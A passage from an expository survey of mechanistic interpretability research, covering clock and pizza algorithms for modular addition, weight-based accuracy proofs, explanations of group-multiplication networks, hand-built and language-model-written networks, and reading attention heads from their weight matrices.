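The pizza factor alone falls from 1 to 0, but the total stays between 0.5 and 0.75. A modest correction removes most of the dependence on a−b, and with it most of the visible difference from a clock.

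Zhong and colleagues had seen the same correction in Model A and called it an "accompanying pizza". Alongside its three main circles, the embedding matrix has three more at twice the frequency, and their contribution to the scores follows the same formula. The main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy and the extra ones alone gave 16.7%, so Zhong and colleagues concluded that the extra circles play little part in the final predictions. This conclusion holds for accuracy, but Yip and colleagues show that such a correction can still change the scores enough to mislead anyone who classifies networks by their scores.

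The clock and pizza formulas also give similar scores. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial scores from each formula and fitted the other one to them. Each formula explained 81% of the variance in the other's scores. The formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, whose average is 2/π and whose average square is 1/2, so the share explained is (2/π)² divided by 1/2, or about 81%. The 86% that the pizza formula explained in the network of Yip and colleagues is therefore barely more than it would explain in a perfect clock network. Similarly, the 75% that the clock formula explained in Model A is about what one would expect from a pizza network.

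A better test is how much variance one formula explains beyond the other. Sager and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers and no attention on addition modulo 31, using many different learning rules. Adding the pizza formula to the clock formula raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 when the scores come from a pizza. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990. They conclude that none of their networks is a pizza, and the evidence for that is strong. The evidence that the networks follow the clock formula closely is weaker, because for most learning rules that formula explained only about half of the variance in the scores.

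### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, for example, a whole number from 0 to 90 can be recovered from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13, because 7 × 13 = 91 and 7 and 13 have no common divisor greater than 1. If the remainder after division by 7 is 3, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the remainder after division by 13 is 10, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number below 91 on both lists.

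The Chinese remainder theorem can't split up a prime modulus such as 59, which has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version of the theorem. A neuron tuned to one frequency is active for a set of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, which they call an approximate coset. The neuron's activity narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, as a remainder does, and neurons at other frequencies narrow it down differently. The correct answer is the candidate supported by the neurons at all frequencies.

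This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs, which the theories in the previous section did not. McCracken and colleagues prove that the required number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, for modulus 59, four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of separating the right answer from every wrong one by more than 0.4, on a scale where each wave has height 1. With a single frequency, the gap is 0.006. In networks they trained on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically. Yip and colleagues trained their networks with modulus 59, and most of those networks have three to five frequencies.

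The Chinese-remainder account describes a network at a coarser level than the clock and pizza accounts do, so by the definition of Méloux and colleagues the explanations are compatible. McCracken and colleagues write that very different clock or pizza circuits can implement the same abstract algorithm. But a coarser explanation fits more networks, so finding that a network matches it reveals less about what that network's weights do.

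Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim. They argue that networks with constant and with ordinary attention compute in the same way, and that the clock does not arise naturally in training. Their argument starts from the input that a first-layer neuron receives before its nonlinear step. They model it as the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b:

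cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If the phases φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the sum of the two waves equals (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ. All neurons of that frequency then depend on only two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, and over all pairs of inputs they fill a disc. If the phases vary independently across neurons, the neurons depend on four numbers, the coordinates of a and b on their separate circles, and over all pairs of inputs these form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock's first step requires a circle of points at the angle w(a+b). The theorem rules this out because a sum of a wave in a and a wave in b contains no product of the two.

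Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the pizza and clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the neurons of one frequency in each. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in those neurons' activations, which form a disc. They then trained 703 networks of each of four kinds and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. In the networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention, most neurons peaked where a and b are equal or close, as expected if the phases for the two inputs are equal. The distributions of peaks for these two kinds were about 0.03 apart on a standard statistical measure. Each was 0.17–0.20 away from the distribution for networks that have no attention and receive a and b side by side, whose activations form a torus.

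A torus network gives clock-like scores without multiplying if each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that a wide layer adds correctly under this condition. Averaging over all pairs of phases gives 0.135 · cos(w(a+b−c)), which does not depend on a−b. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same relation between phases in trained two-layer networks. The phase doubling that Yip and colleagues found is the special case in which both input phases are equal.

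The scores cos(w(a+b−c)) can therefore come from at least three mechanisms: multiplication in the attention heads, a disc with a correction at twice the frequency, and a torus. So networks can use the "same algorithm" and still differ in distance irrelevance, because the disc describes the MLP layer's input and distance irrelevance is measured on the network's output. A correction like the one Yip and colleagues found can turn a disc into scores that don't depend on a−b. McCracken and colleagues saw weak secondary frequencies in a clock network, although these fade as networks get wider. Nobody has shown that these frequencies explain Model B's high distance irrelevance.

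The difference in gradients is harder to explain away. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed both of Zhong's measures, using every combination of a, b and c for gradient symmetricity. On both measures, the values for the two kinds of attention overlapped. But on gradient symmetricity the two groups were 0.78 apart. They label this a very strong difference in their table, yet in the text they call the networks very close under all metrics. One possible reason for the gap is that gradients also reflect sensitivity to changes in the embeddings that no real input would produce. Ordinary attention would react to such changes even if its output on real inputs forms a disc.

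The claim that clocks do not occur also depends on the model of the neuron. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report in an appendix that some first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention receive a term that depends on a+b, and that attention there works as a weak nonlinearity. This is consistent with the findings of Nanda and colleagues, in whose transformer the attention heads do part of the multiplication. That network is partly a clock, but one can see this in its weights only after multiplying out the attention matrices.

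The phases are the most useful thing to read from these networks because they distinguish a disc from a torus when the scores look the same. Yip and colleagues read the phases from the weight matrices, which is straightforward when attention is constant. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues estimated them from activations, by finding the inputs at which each neuron peaks. Their evidence for networks with ordinary attention therefore still comes from running the network on every input.

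## Proving a network's accuracy from its weights

The bound that Yip and colleagues proved for their integral covers one step of a network's computation. Gross and colleagues had already proposed proving a minimum accuracy for a whole network and using a mechanistic explanation of the network to shorten the proof.

Anyone can prove a small network's accuracy without understanding it, by running it on every possible input and counting the right answers. The record of that computation is a proof of the exact accuracy, but it is extremely long. At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. An explanation is useful here if it leads to a proof that is much shorter than the exhaustive one and still guarantees a high accuracy.

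Gross and colleagues write a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, then prove that for any weights this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. A wrong explanation can therefore lower the guaranteed accuracy but cannot make the guarantee false. The whole proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

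Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no MLP layer, and on average they got 99.92% of inputs right. Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

In these networks, one product of weight matrices, the QK circuit, gives the score that determines how much attention each number gets. This score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. Another product, the OV circuit, shows how attending to a number changes each output score. For almost every number, attending to it raises its own output score the most. The head therefore attends mostly to the largest number and copies it.

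One of their proofs, which they call cubic, uses only part of this explanation:

1. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. Mixing two smaller numbers cannot help a wrong answer more than the worse of the two would on its own. To show that the network is right on (40, 5, 20, 12), it is enough to check sequences such as (40, 5, 5, 12) and (40, 20, 20, 12), which contain the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other.
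2. There are only about 87,000 ways to choose those three numbers. For each choice, the program assumes the least favourable order and computes the scores from matrices that it has multiplied out in advance.
3. The program counts the original sequences for which every simplified version passes.

This takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, four million times fewer than running every input, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. The first step has to use the network's real attention scores. If the program assumed that all the attention could go to the worst number, the guarantee would be 0%, because a head that puts no attention on the largest number cannot copy it.

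The saving in computation grows with the length of the input. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than any computer could perform. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

### Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on the four-number networks. The table shows five of them.

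| Proof | What it uses from the explanation | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The output is a sum of separate parts, and order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also: larger numbers get more attention, so the program can treat all much smaller numbers alike | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank | Also: a single pattern accounts for nearly all of the attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
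| Quadratic | The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The sub-cubic proof needs one-sixteenth as much computation as the cubic proof, but the accuracy it guarantees is 25 percentage points lower. The last two proofs save no computation at this size, though parts of their computation would increase more slowly with vocabulary size.

The quality of the explanation also matters among proofs of the same length. The low-rank proofs use one pattern to approximate the whole matrix of attention scores. That pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next one, but the ratio varies between networks. Networks with a higher ratio, which the explanation fits better, tended to get better guarantees.

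### How small errors add up

The attention scores come from multiplying four weight matrices. Gross and colleagues separate out the strongest patterns in each matrix, which the program can handle exactly. The remainder is a product of four matrices that look like random noise. In one network they examined closely, entries in the same row of this product differ by at most 1.85. This is harmless because a number's score rises by about 7, in the same units, each time the number increases by 1.

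To find the figure of 1.85, however, the program has to multiply all four matrices together, and a shorter proof needs to avoid that work. Methods that need less computation give much larger limits.

| How the program limits the leftover difference | Limit |
|---|---|
| Multiplies out all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiplies out some of them | 5.67 |
| Multiplies the largest factors by which each can stretch a vector | 43 |
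| Chains together the largest differences within rows | 97 |
| Multiplies the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

A limit of 2,732 is useless because the scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440. Switching from the method that gives a limit of 5.67 to the one that gives 97 lowered this network's guaranteed accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

The limits that take little compute to prove are so high because they allow for the worst case, in which the errors in all four matrices line up perfectly. Real errors mostly cancel, but proving a lower limit requires an explanation of why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists. This is a serious problem for larger networks, since the errors can multiply with each added layer.

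### Three accounts of group multiplication

Proofs can also help compare rival explanations. The best example comes from networks that multiply in a finite group. A group is a collection of operations in which doing one operation after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the collection. One operation changes nothing, and every operation can be undone. For example, the six ways to rearrange three cards form a group called S3. Swapping the first two cards of ABC gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB, so order matters in S3, unlike in addition on a clock.

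S5, the group of rearrangements of five items, has 120 members. The networks take two of them, x and y, and have to name the one that has the same effect as doing y and then x. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. With one hidden layer, the score of each possible answer z is

score(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · max(0, lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

For each neuron i, the left values lᵢ, the right values rᵢ and the output values uᵢ are lists of 120 numbers that anyone can compute from the weights. Three groups of researchers found different patterns in these lists.

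**Matrices.** *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained the lists with representations. A representation gives each rearrangement a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. On a clock, the matrices are rotations. In this account, the network looks up the matrices of x and y, and its neurons multiply them. The score for z is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of that result times the inverse of z's matrix. For the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. For clock rotations, the trace is 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the clock formula.

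In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two representations of S5 accounted for essentially all the variance in the input weights and 94% in the output weights. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the "sign" is 1 or −1 depending on whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used only the standard representation, seven used only the sign and two never fired. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the neurons' nonlinear step carries out the multiplication for the standard representation, so their evidence for the multiplication came from activations.

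**Cosets.** Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same design and found that each neuron's left and right values take only a few distinct levels. Suppose a neuron deals with whether item 5 ends up in place 1. Its right value depends only on where y moves item 5, and its left value depends only on which place x empties into place 1:

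| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left value, if x moves this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right value, if y moves item 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two values cancel exactly when the places match, which is when item 5 ends up in place 1. If y moves item 5 to place 2 and x moves place 1 to place 1, the total is 4 − 2 = 2 and the neuron fires. This rules out item 5 being in place 1, so the output weights give higher scores to the answers that put it elsewhere. When the total is negative, the neuron does not fire, so another neuron with the signs reversed has to cover those cases. With neurons for all 25 combinations of item and place, the network can identify any rearrangement by elimination.

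The 24 rearrangements that share a level form a coset, which is the set produced by combining each member of a subgroup, such as all the rearrangements that leave item 5 in place, with one fixed rearrangement. In the networks that Stander and colleagues trained on S5 and S6, more than 99% of neurons had values that varied less within cosets than overall. For most of these neurons, the variance within cosets was below a millionth of the total. Removing the neurons that lacked this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 S5 networks.

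Stander and colleagues argue that the network counts cosets, which makes its scores look like traces. The trace of a standard matrix is the number of items its rearrangement leaves in place, minus one. Counting the items that z and the right answer put in the same place therefore gives the same scores as the matrix account, apart from a constant. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons multiply matrices, except for the sign.

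**ρ-sets.** Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both patterns hold in all the networks they examined, and that together they imply a more specific one. The standard matrices of S5 shuffle five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, one for each item. (For S4, the points are the four corners of a tetrahedron.) Wu and colleagues call such a set of points a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation. Each neuron corresponds to two of these points, b and b′, and a direction a. Up to scaling, its values are

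l(x) = b · ρ(x)a  r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′  u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′

The levels 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example are the heights of the five points along direction a. The ρ-set account specifies three things that the other accounts don't. It ties the output values to the input values, requires the same direction a for all neurons of a circuit, and requires all 25 pairs of points to occur with equal total strength. Changing x or y then only shuffles the pairs, so the network handles all 14,400 inputs in the same way.

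The account also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues. S5 has another representation with 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learn it less often than the standard one. The smallest ρ-set for this other representation has ten points, so it needs 100 neurons, while the standard one needs 25.

### Testing the accounts with a proof

Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with interventions. For example, exchanging the left and right input weights reduced accuracy to 1%, and replacing max(0, t) with the absolute value |t| reduced the loss. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups that could produce useful cosets, so the coset account cannot be true there. All the interventions still had effects in the same direction as in the original experiments. Passing these tests was therefore weak evidence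 for the coset account, although failing them could have refuted it.

Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a program, which they call a verifier, that turns an explanation into a guaranteed accuracy:

1. It builds an idealized network whose weights follow the explanation exactly.
2. It computes the margin by which the idealized network prefers the right answer to any wrong one. Under the ρ-set account this takes a single run, because all inputs are equivalent.
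3. For each input, it uses the differences between the two networks' weights to limit how far their scores can diverge.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than that limit. On those inputs the real network must also be right.

They ran the verifier on 100 networks trained on S5. For 45 of them, the ρ-set account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The average guarantee was 50.4%, because most of the others were close to zero. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The difference is modest but grows with the size of the group.

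Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor guarantees and found that many did not match the ρ-set account. In some, the neurons did not all have the same direction a, and in others, some pairs of points were missing. In the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

The coset account gave an accuracy guarantee of 0% for every network because it leaves too much unspecified. For example, the left values in the table above could be 4, 3.99, 0, −2 and −4, with matching right values, and they would still cancel in exactly the right cases. But the neuron would then barely distinguish place 1 from place 2. The account also says only that the output values are lower inside a coset than outside it, and it doesn't mention the bias. The verifier has to use the worst case for all of these details, and the resulting limit on the divergence was far larger than the margin.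 Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either.

### What a guarantee rules out

A guarantee of 95% on S5 means that the network gets at most 720 of the 14,400 inputs wrong. It also shows that the real weights are close enough to the idealized ones for the explanation to account for nearly all the right answers. It does not show that the explanation is the only one, since a ρ-set network also has neurons whose values are constant on cosets, and its input values are combinations of matrix entries.

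A low guarantee is harder to interpret, because the proof may be weak even when the explanation is true. Suppose one part of a score is +10 for one input and −10 for another, and a second part is the exact opposite. The total is always zero, but a program that takes the worst case of each part separately gets −20. Moving the shared variation into one part before taking the worst case avoids this. Gross and colleagues' sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2% accuracy with this change and 34.9% without it, for the same networks and about the same number of operations. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset verifier may likewise have been too pessimistic, and that turning an informal explanation into a proof always involves some judgement.

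### Automating and relaxing the proofs

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes these proofs as a way to assess mechanistic explanations found by any other method. The tightness of the guarantee measures an explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. The main obstacle is that researchers have had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes deriving the proofs from a sparse crosscoder, a substitute model trained to describe several of a network's layers with one shared set of features.

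*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates a different kind of guarantee. Its algorithms search vision models for circuits and use existing verification software to prove that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. This shows that the circuit's components are sufficient in that region, but not which algorithm they carry out or how accurate the model is overall.

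Gross and colleagues suggest another way to deal with errors that add up, which is to estimate their typical total instead of the worst case. If 100 errors of size 1 all have the same sign, they add up to 100, but with random signs their total is usually about 10 in magnitude. This estimate could still come from the weights alone, without running the network on sample inputs. It would not be a proof, and it could be badly wrong if the errors were related in a way nobody had noticed.

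## Building the network by hand from its explanation

Wu and colleagues' verifier builds an idealized network from an explanation and measures how far the real weights are from it. A more direct test is to run the idealized network. The researcher chooses weights using only the explanation, replaces the trained weights with them, and measures how much of the original behaviour the network reproduces.

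Researchers usually compare the performance that a hand-built component restores with the performance lost by removing the original. Suppose a network classifies 70% of images correctly, but only 60% after someone sets a group of its neurons to zero. If hand-built neurons in their place raise accuracy to 68%, they restore eight of the ten lost percentage points.

The test is strict only if the weights come from the explanation alone. Nanda and colleagues replaced most of their transformer's neurons with formulas fitted to activations. This does not qualify, because the fitting can make up for details that the explanation leaves out.

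### Artificial curve detectors

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built artificial versions of the curve detectors in InceptionV1, the image classifier from *Zoom In*. They first worked out from the weights how the network's early layers assemble a curve from edges and lines, then wrote a small network from scratch based on the same ideas. The weights between two detectors depend largely on the angle between them, so rules can set thousands of weights that would otherwise have to be chosen one by one.

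The artificial neurons responded approximately as the trained ones do to synthetic images of curves across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the explanation covers how the neurons respond to curves, but weaker evidence about photographs, where a trained neuron may also react to things that are not curves.

Later work also questions whether single neurons were the right things to copy. Gorton (2024) studied InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The autoencoders revealed more curve detectors, for orientations between those of the known neurons. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the neurons and the autoencoder features each capture part of one continuous variable, the curve's orientation, which a single block of several directions can represent whole. On this view, the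 neurons that respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees are picking up a wave that completes two cycles per full turn of the curve. A hand-made copy of each neuron would pass the test whether the right unit is the neuron or the block.

### A formula for modular addition

Modular addition allows a purer version of the test, because someone can write every weight as a formula. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, did this for a network with one hidden layer, no attention and no constants, whose neurons square their totals instead of applying a ReLU. To add a and b modulo p, neuron number k gets these weights, with w = 2πk/p:

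- from input a: cos(wa + φ)
- from input b: cos(wb + ψ)
- to the score of answer c: cos(wc + φ + ψ)

Each neuron has its own random phases φ and ψ. The output phase must equal the sum of the two input phases, the same relation that makes a torus network add correctly.

The neuron's total is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ). Squaring it produces the squares of the two cosines and twice their product, which is

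2 cos(wa + φ) cos(wb + ψ) = cos(w(a+b) + φ + ψ) + cos(w(a−b) + φ − ψ)

The output weight then multiplies everything by cos(wc + φ + ψ). For the first term on the right, this gives

cos(w(a+b) + φ + ψ) · cos(wc + φ + ψ) = ½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ½ cos(w(a+b+c) + 2φ + 2ψ)

Only the term ½ cos(w(a+b−c)) does not depend on the phases. For the right answer, this term is ½ in every neuron, so the contributions add up. For a wrong answer, its values across the neurons are spread evenly over a cosine wave and sum to zero if the neurons cover all frequencies equally. Every other term keeps a random phase, so it is negative as often as positive and mostly cancels across the neurons.

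For example, with p = 97 and 970 neurons, ten for each value of k, the right answer scores 485 before scaling, and the leftover terms typically add or subtract about 30. With 97 neurons, the right answer scores about 49 and the leftover terms are about 10, which is close enough for some sums to come out wrong. Gromov likewise found that the formula's accuracy rises with the network's width. The formula also works with ReLU neurons, though it needs more of them to reach 100% accuracy.

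The same weight formula solves any task of the form f(a) + g(b), such as a² + b², after substituting f(a) for a and g(b) for b. For (a+b)² the formula gets only about half the answers right, because it has to undo the squaring and most squares have two roots. Gromov found no formula for modular multiplication, although the same kind of network can learn it.

A formula that solves the task is not necessarily the one trained networks follow, so Gromov also examined trained weights. Their output phase was close to the sum of the input phases, and closer with AdamW, a popular training algorithm, than with plain gradient descent. The formula describes this main mechanism but leaves out how training arranged the phases. They were not independent random numbers, and their arrangement made the leftover terms cancel better, so trained networks could reach a higher accuracy than the formula at the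 same width.

We can tell how far such a match extends to other networks only by checking their trained weights. In the ReLU networks of Yip and colleagues, the corresponding relation held often but not always.

### Compiling programs into transformers

A researcher can also start with a program and have software turn it into weights. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) lists two well-known precursors. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues published RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into working transformer weights.

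RASP has operations that change each item of a sequence separately, which an MLP layer can do. It also has a pair of operations for moving information, which an attention head can do: "select" chooses the positions that each position looks at, and "aggregate" averages what it finds there. A program that computes what share of the letters so far are x needs one of each kind:

1. Mark each letter with 1 if it is x and 0 otherwise. For "axxb" this gives 0, 1, 1, 0.
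2. At each position, average the marks up to that point. This gives 0, ½, ⅔, ½.

In the compiled transformer, each of these variables has its own place in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. One component writes the marks, and an attention head writes the averages by attending equally to the current position and all earlier ones.

The compiler builds the network from a known explanation, so researchers can check interpretability methods against that explanation. For example, they can tell when a method for finding circuits picks out the wrong head. Compiled networks also provide labelled examples for training a model to recover programs from weights.

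Networks built from programs have very different weights from trained ones. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examined 21 transformers that a language model wrote for language tasks and found that 99% of their parameters were exactly zero. Of the rest, 95% were small integers or powers of two. A method that works on such simple weights may still fail on a trained network, where features overlap.

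### Language models that write weights

Those transformers come from experiments in November 2026 on "weight-space programming", in which a general-purpose language model reads, edits or writes another network's weights without training it. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reports the original experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes repeating them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks and different games.

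| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game a small network plays | 4 of 4 games | 14 of 20 attempts (13,586 weights) |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 3 of 3 shapes (23,824 weights) | 9 of 15 attempts (28,000 weights) |
| Name the language of a text model from its middle layers (7 million weights) | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Tell which of two models with 270 million parameters always agrees with the user | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |
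| Repair a failing control network in one reply | A stalled car succeeds in 100% of episodes | A car: 0% to 99.9–100%; a lunar lander: 0% to 68–86% |
| Write a game-playing network with no test runs | Beats networks trained for 100 million steps on 3 games | Beats networks trained for 100,000 steps on 4 of 5 games |
| Write a Go network of 1.5 million weights with no test games | Wins over half its games against two small trained networks | Wins 85–94% against three trained networks |
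| Improve a language model with 0.8 billion parameters at mathematics | 7.9% to 48.1% | 6.7% to 58.1% |

The columns can't be used to rank the two models, because the networks and opponents differ. Kundu's strongest Go opponent, for instance, had trained on 0.71 million games, and the original one on 20 million. The evidence within the first column is also uneven. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that some of the original results rest on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers. Kundu made several attempts at most tasks and wrote the grading rules in advance.

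For this section's question, the written networks are the most informative, because each one is an explanation turned into weights. One of Claude's networks balances a pole on a moving cart. It has 4,610 weights, of which six are not zero, and it computes

position + 1.7 × speed + 19 × tilt + 3.5 × tilting speed

If the total is positive, the cart moves right. The hand-built network scored the maximum of 500, as did the network Kundu trained for 5 million steps. Their equal scores don't show whether the trained network uses this formula, and there is no particular reason to expect it to.

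Most of the other written networks were likewise textbook controllers implemented with a few neurons. The networks in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* seem to be solutions that training would not have found. Networks of the same design failed when researchers trained them from scratch, and one standard training update to a written network eliminated most of its success.

A failed construction is also hard to interpret. In one of Kundu's experiments, Claude could try out a network for the Atari game Breakout in five batches of test games. The last batch exposed a sign error, which Claude corrected with no tests left, and the final network scored zero in all 100 games. The correction had set one constant to −2.5, so the network's score for serving the ball was always below its score of 0 for "do nothing". The best version Claude had tested would have scored 31.7, more than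 the trained network's 27.5. Judging the strategy by the final score would have meant rejecting a good explanation because of one wrong number.

### Different edits, same improvement

Editing an existing network is a partial version of the same test, but the mathematics result shows that a successful edit can provide little evidence for an explanation. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, tends to repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. In the original study, 93% of its answers to a standard set of 500 problems hit that limit.

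Researchers have now found several ways to stop this:

- GPT-6 Astra traced the loops to one direction that two MLP layers write into the residual stream, and subtracted it there. This changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.
- Claude left the inside of the model alone. It rescaled the last step before the output and changed the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning.
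- Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used a standard optimization method to choose the changes to the weights. It took a couple of runs of about a minute each, and altered one-eighth as many weights as Astra's edit for the same effect.

Barry adds that a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the activations, has the same effect without changing the weights. So the improvement supports the claim that loops were hurting the model's performance, but it cannot show that the loops come from the two layers Astra edited. The same caution applies to hand edits guided by a decomposition of the weights into parts.

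In Kundu's controls, rescaling the last step alone, which makes the model choose its words more randomly, raised the mathematics score from 6.7% to 21–22%, about a third of the gain. It also accounted for nearly all of the improvement in following instructions. Neither Astra nor Claude could improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, which suggests that the edits removed an obstacle rather than adding mathematical ability.

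### Reading weights as text

The reading tasks run in the opposite direction, from weights to an explanation, and their results reflect both analysis of the weights and recall. Kundu's Atari networks take 128 bytes of the console's memory as input. Claude correctly picked out the bytes with unusually large weights, then usually identified the game by matching those bytes to memory maps recalled from published work. For Ms. Pac-Man, it again found the important bytes but recalled no matching map, and all five attempts were wrong.

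The original game test was easier in one respect because its prompt labelled the input channels, for example as "agent" or "moving objects", as Goedecke (2026) notes in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*. Three lines of code then turn the first layer's weights into a heat map from which most people could guess the game.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) separated analysis from recall more cleanly by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, without tools or class names. One classifier had learned CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in which classes 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Claude found this split in the last layer's weights and named the dataset with 90% confidence.

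Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the new group but named the classes in the old order, so it labeled output 2 a bird when it was an airplane. When Ahmed scrambled the values within every weight array, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, at 45%. Claude also mistook a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. Claude got the grouping from the weights but the meanings from memory, and a reader can't tell the two apart from its answers alone.

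Claude did better on questions about the network's structure than on questions about its training data. In Kundu's text models, some attention heads copy by finding an earlier occurrence of the current character and repeating what followed it. Claude's list included the strongest copying head in all 15 attempts, although it could not run the model and did not have its input or output layers. In every attempt, it multiplied each head's weight matrices together and searched the products for this pattern. All 15 attempts also gave the training language as English, which was right for only one of the three models.

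## Reading attention heads from their weight matrices

Claude could find the copying heads in Kundu's text models from the weights alone. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is possible. It shows that each head in a small transformer with no MLP layers amounts to two tables, one setting which tokens the head attends to and the other setting how those tokens affect the output. Ordinary models are much harder to read because they also have MLP layers and normalization, which the paper leaves out.

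### Two tables per head

A head has four weight matrices. Two of them, W_Q and W_K, produce the attention scores. If x_d is the vector at the present position and x_s the vector at an earlier one, the score is

score(d, s) = (W_Q x_d) · (W_K x_s) = x_dᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_s

The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives fractions A(d, s) that add up to one. The other two matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head adds to the vector at the present position:

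Σₛ A(d, s) · W_O W_V x_s

The four matrices only matter through two products, W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V. In a transformer with a single attention layer, x_s is simply the embedding of the token (a word or word fragment) at position s. Whatever the head adds goes straight to the unembedding matrix W_U, which turns a vector into a score for each possible next token. Multiplying the embedding matrix W_E and W_U into the two products gives tables with one row and one column per token:

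QK circuit = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

OV circuit = W_U W_O W_V W_E

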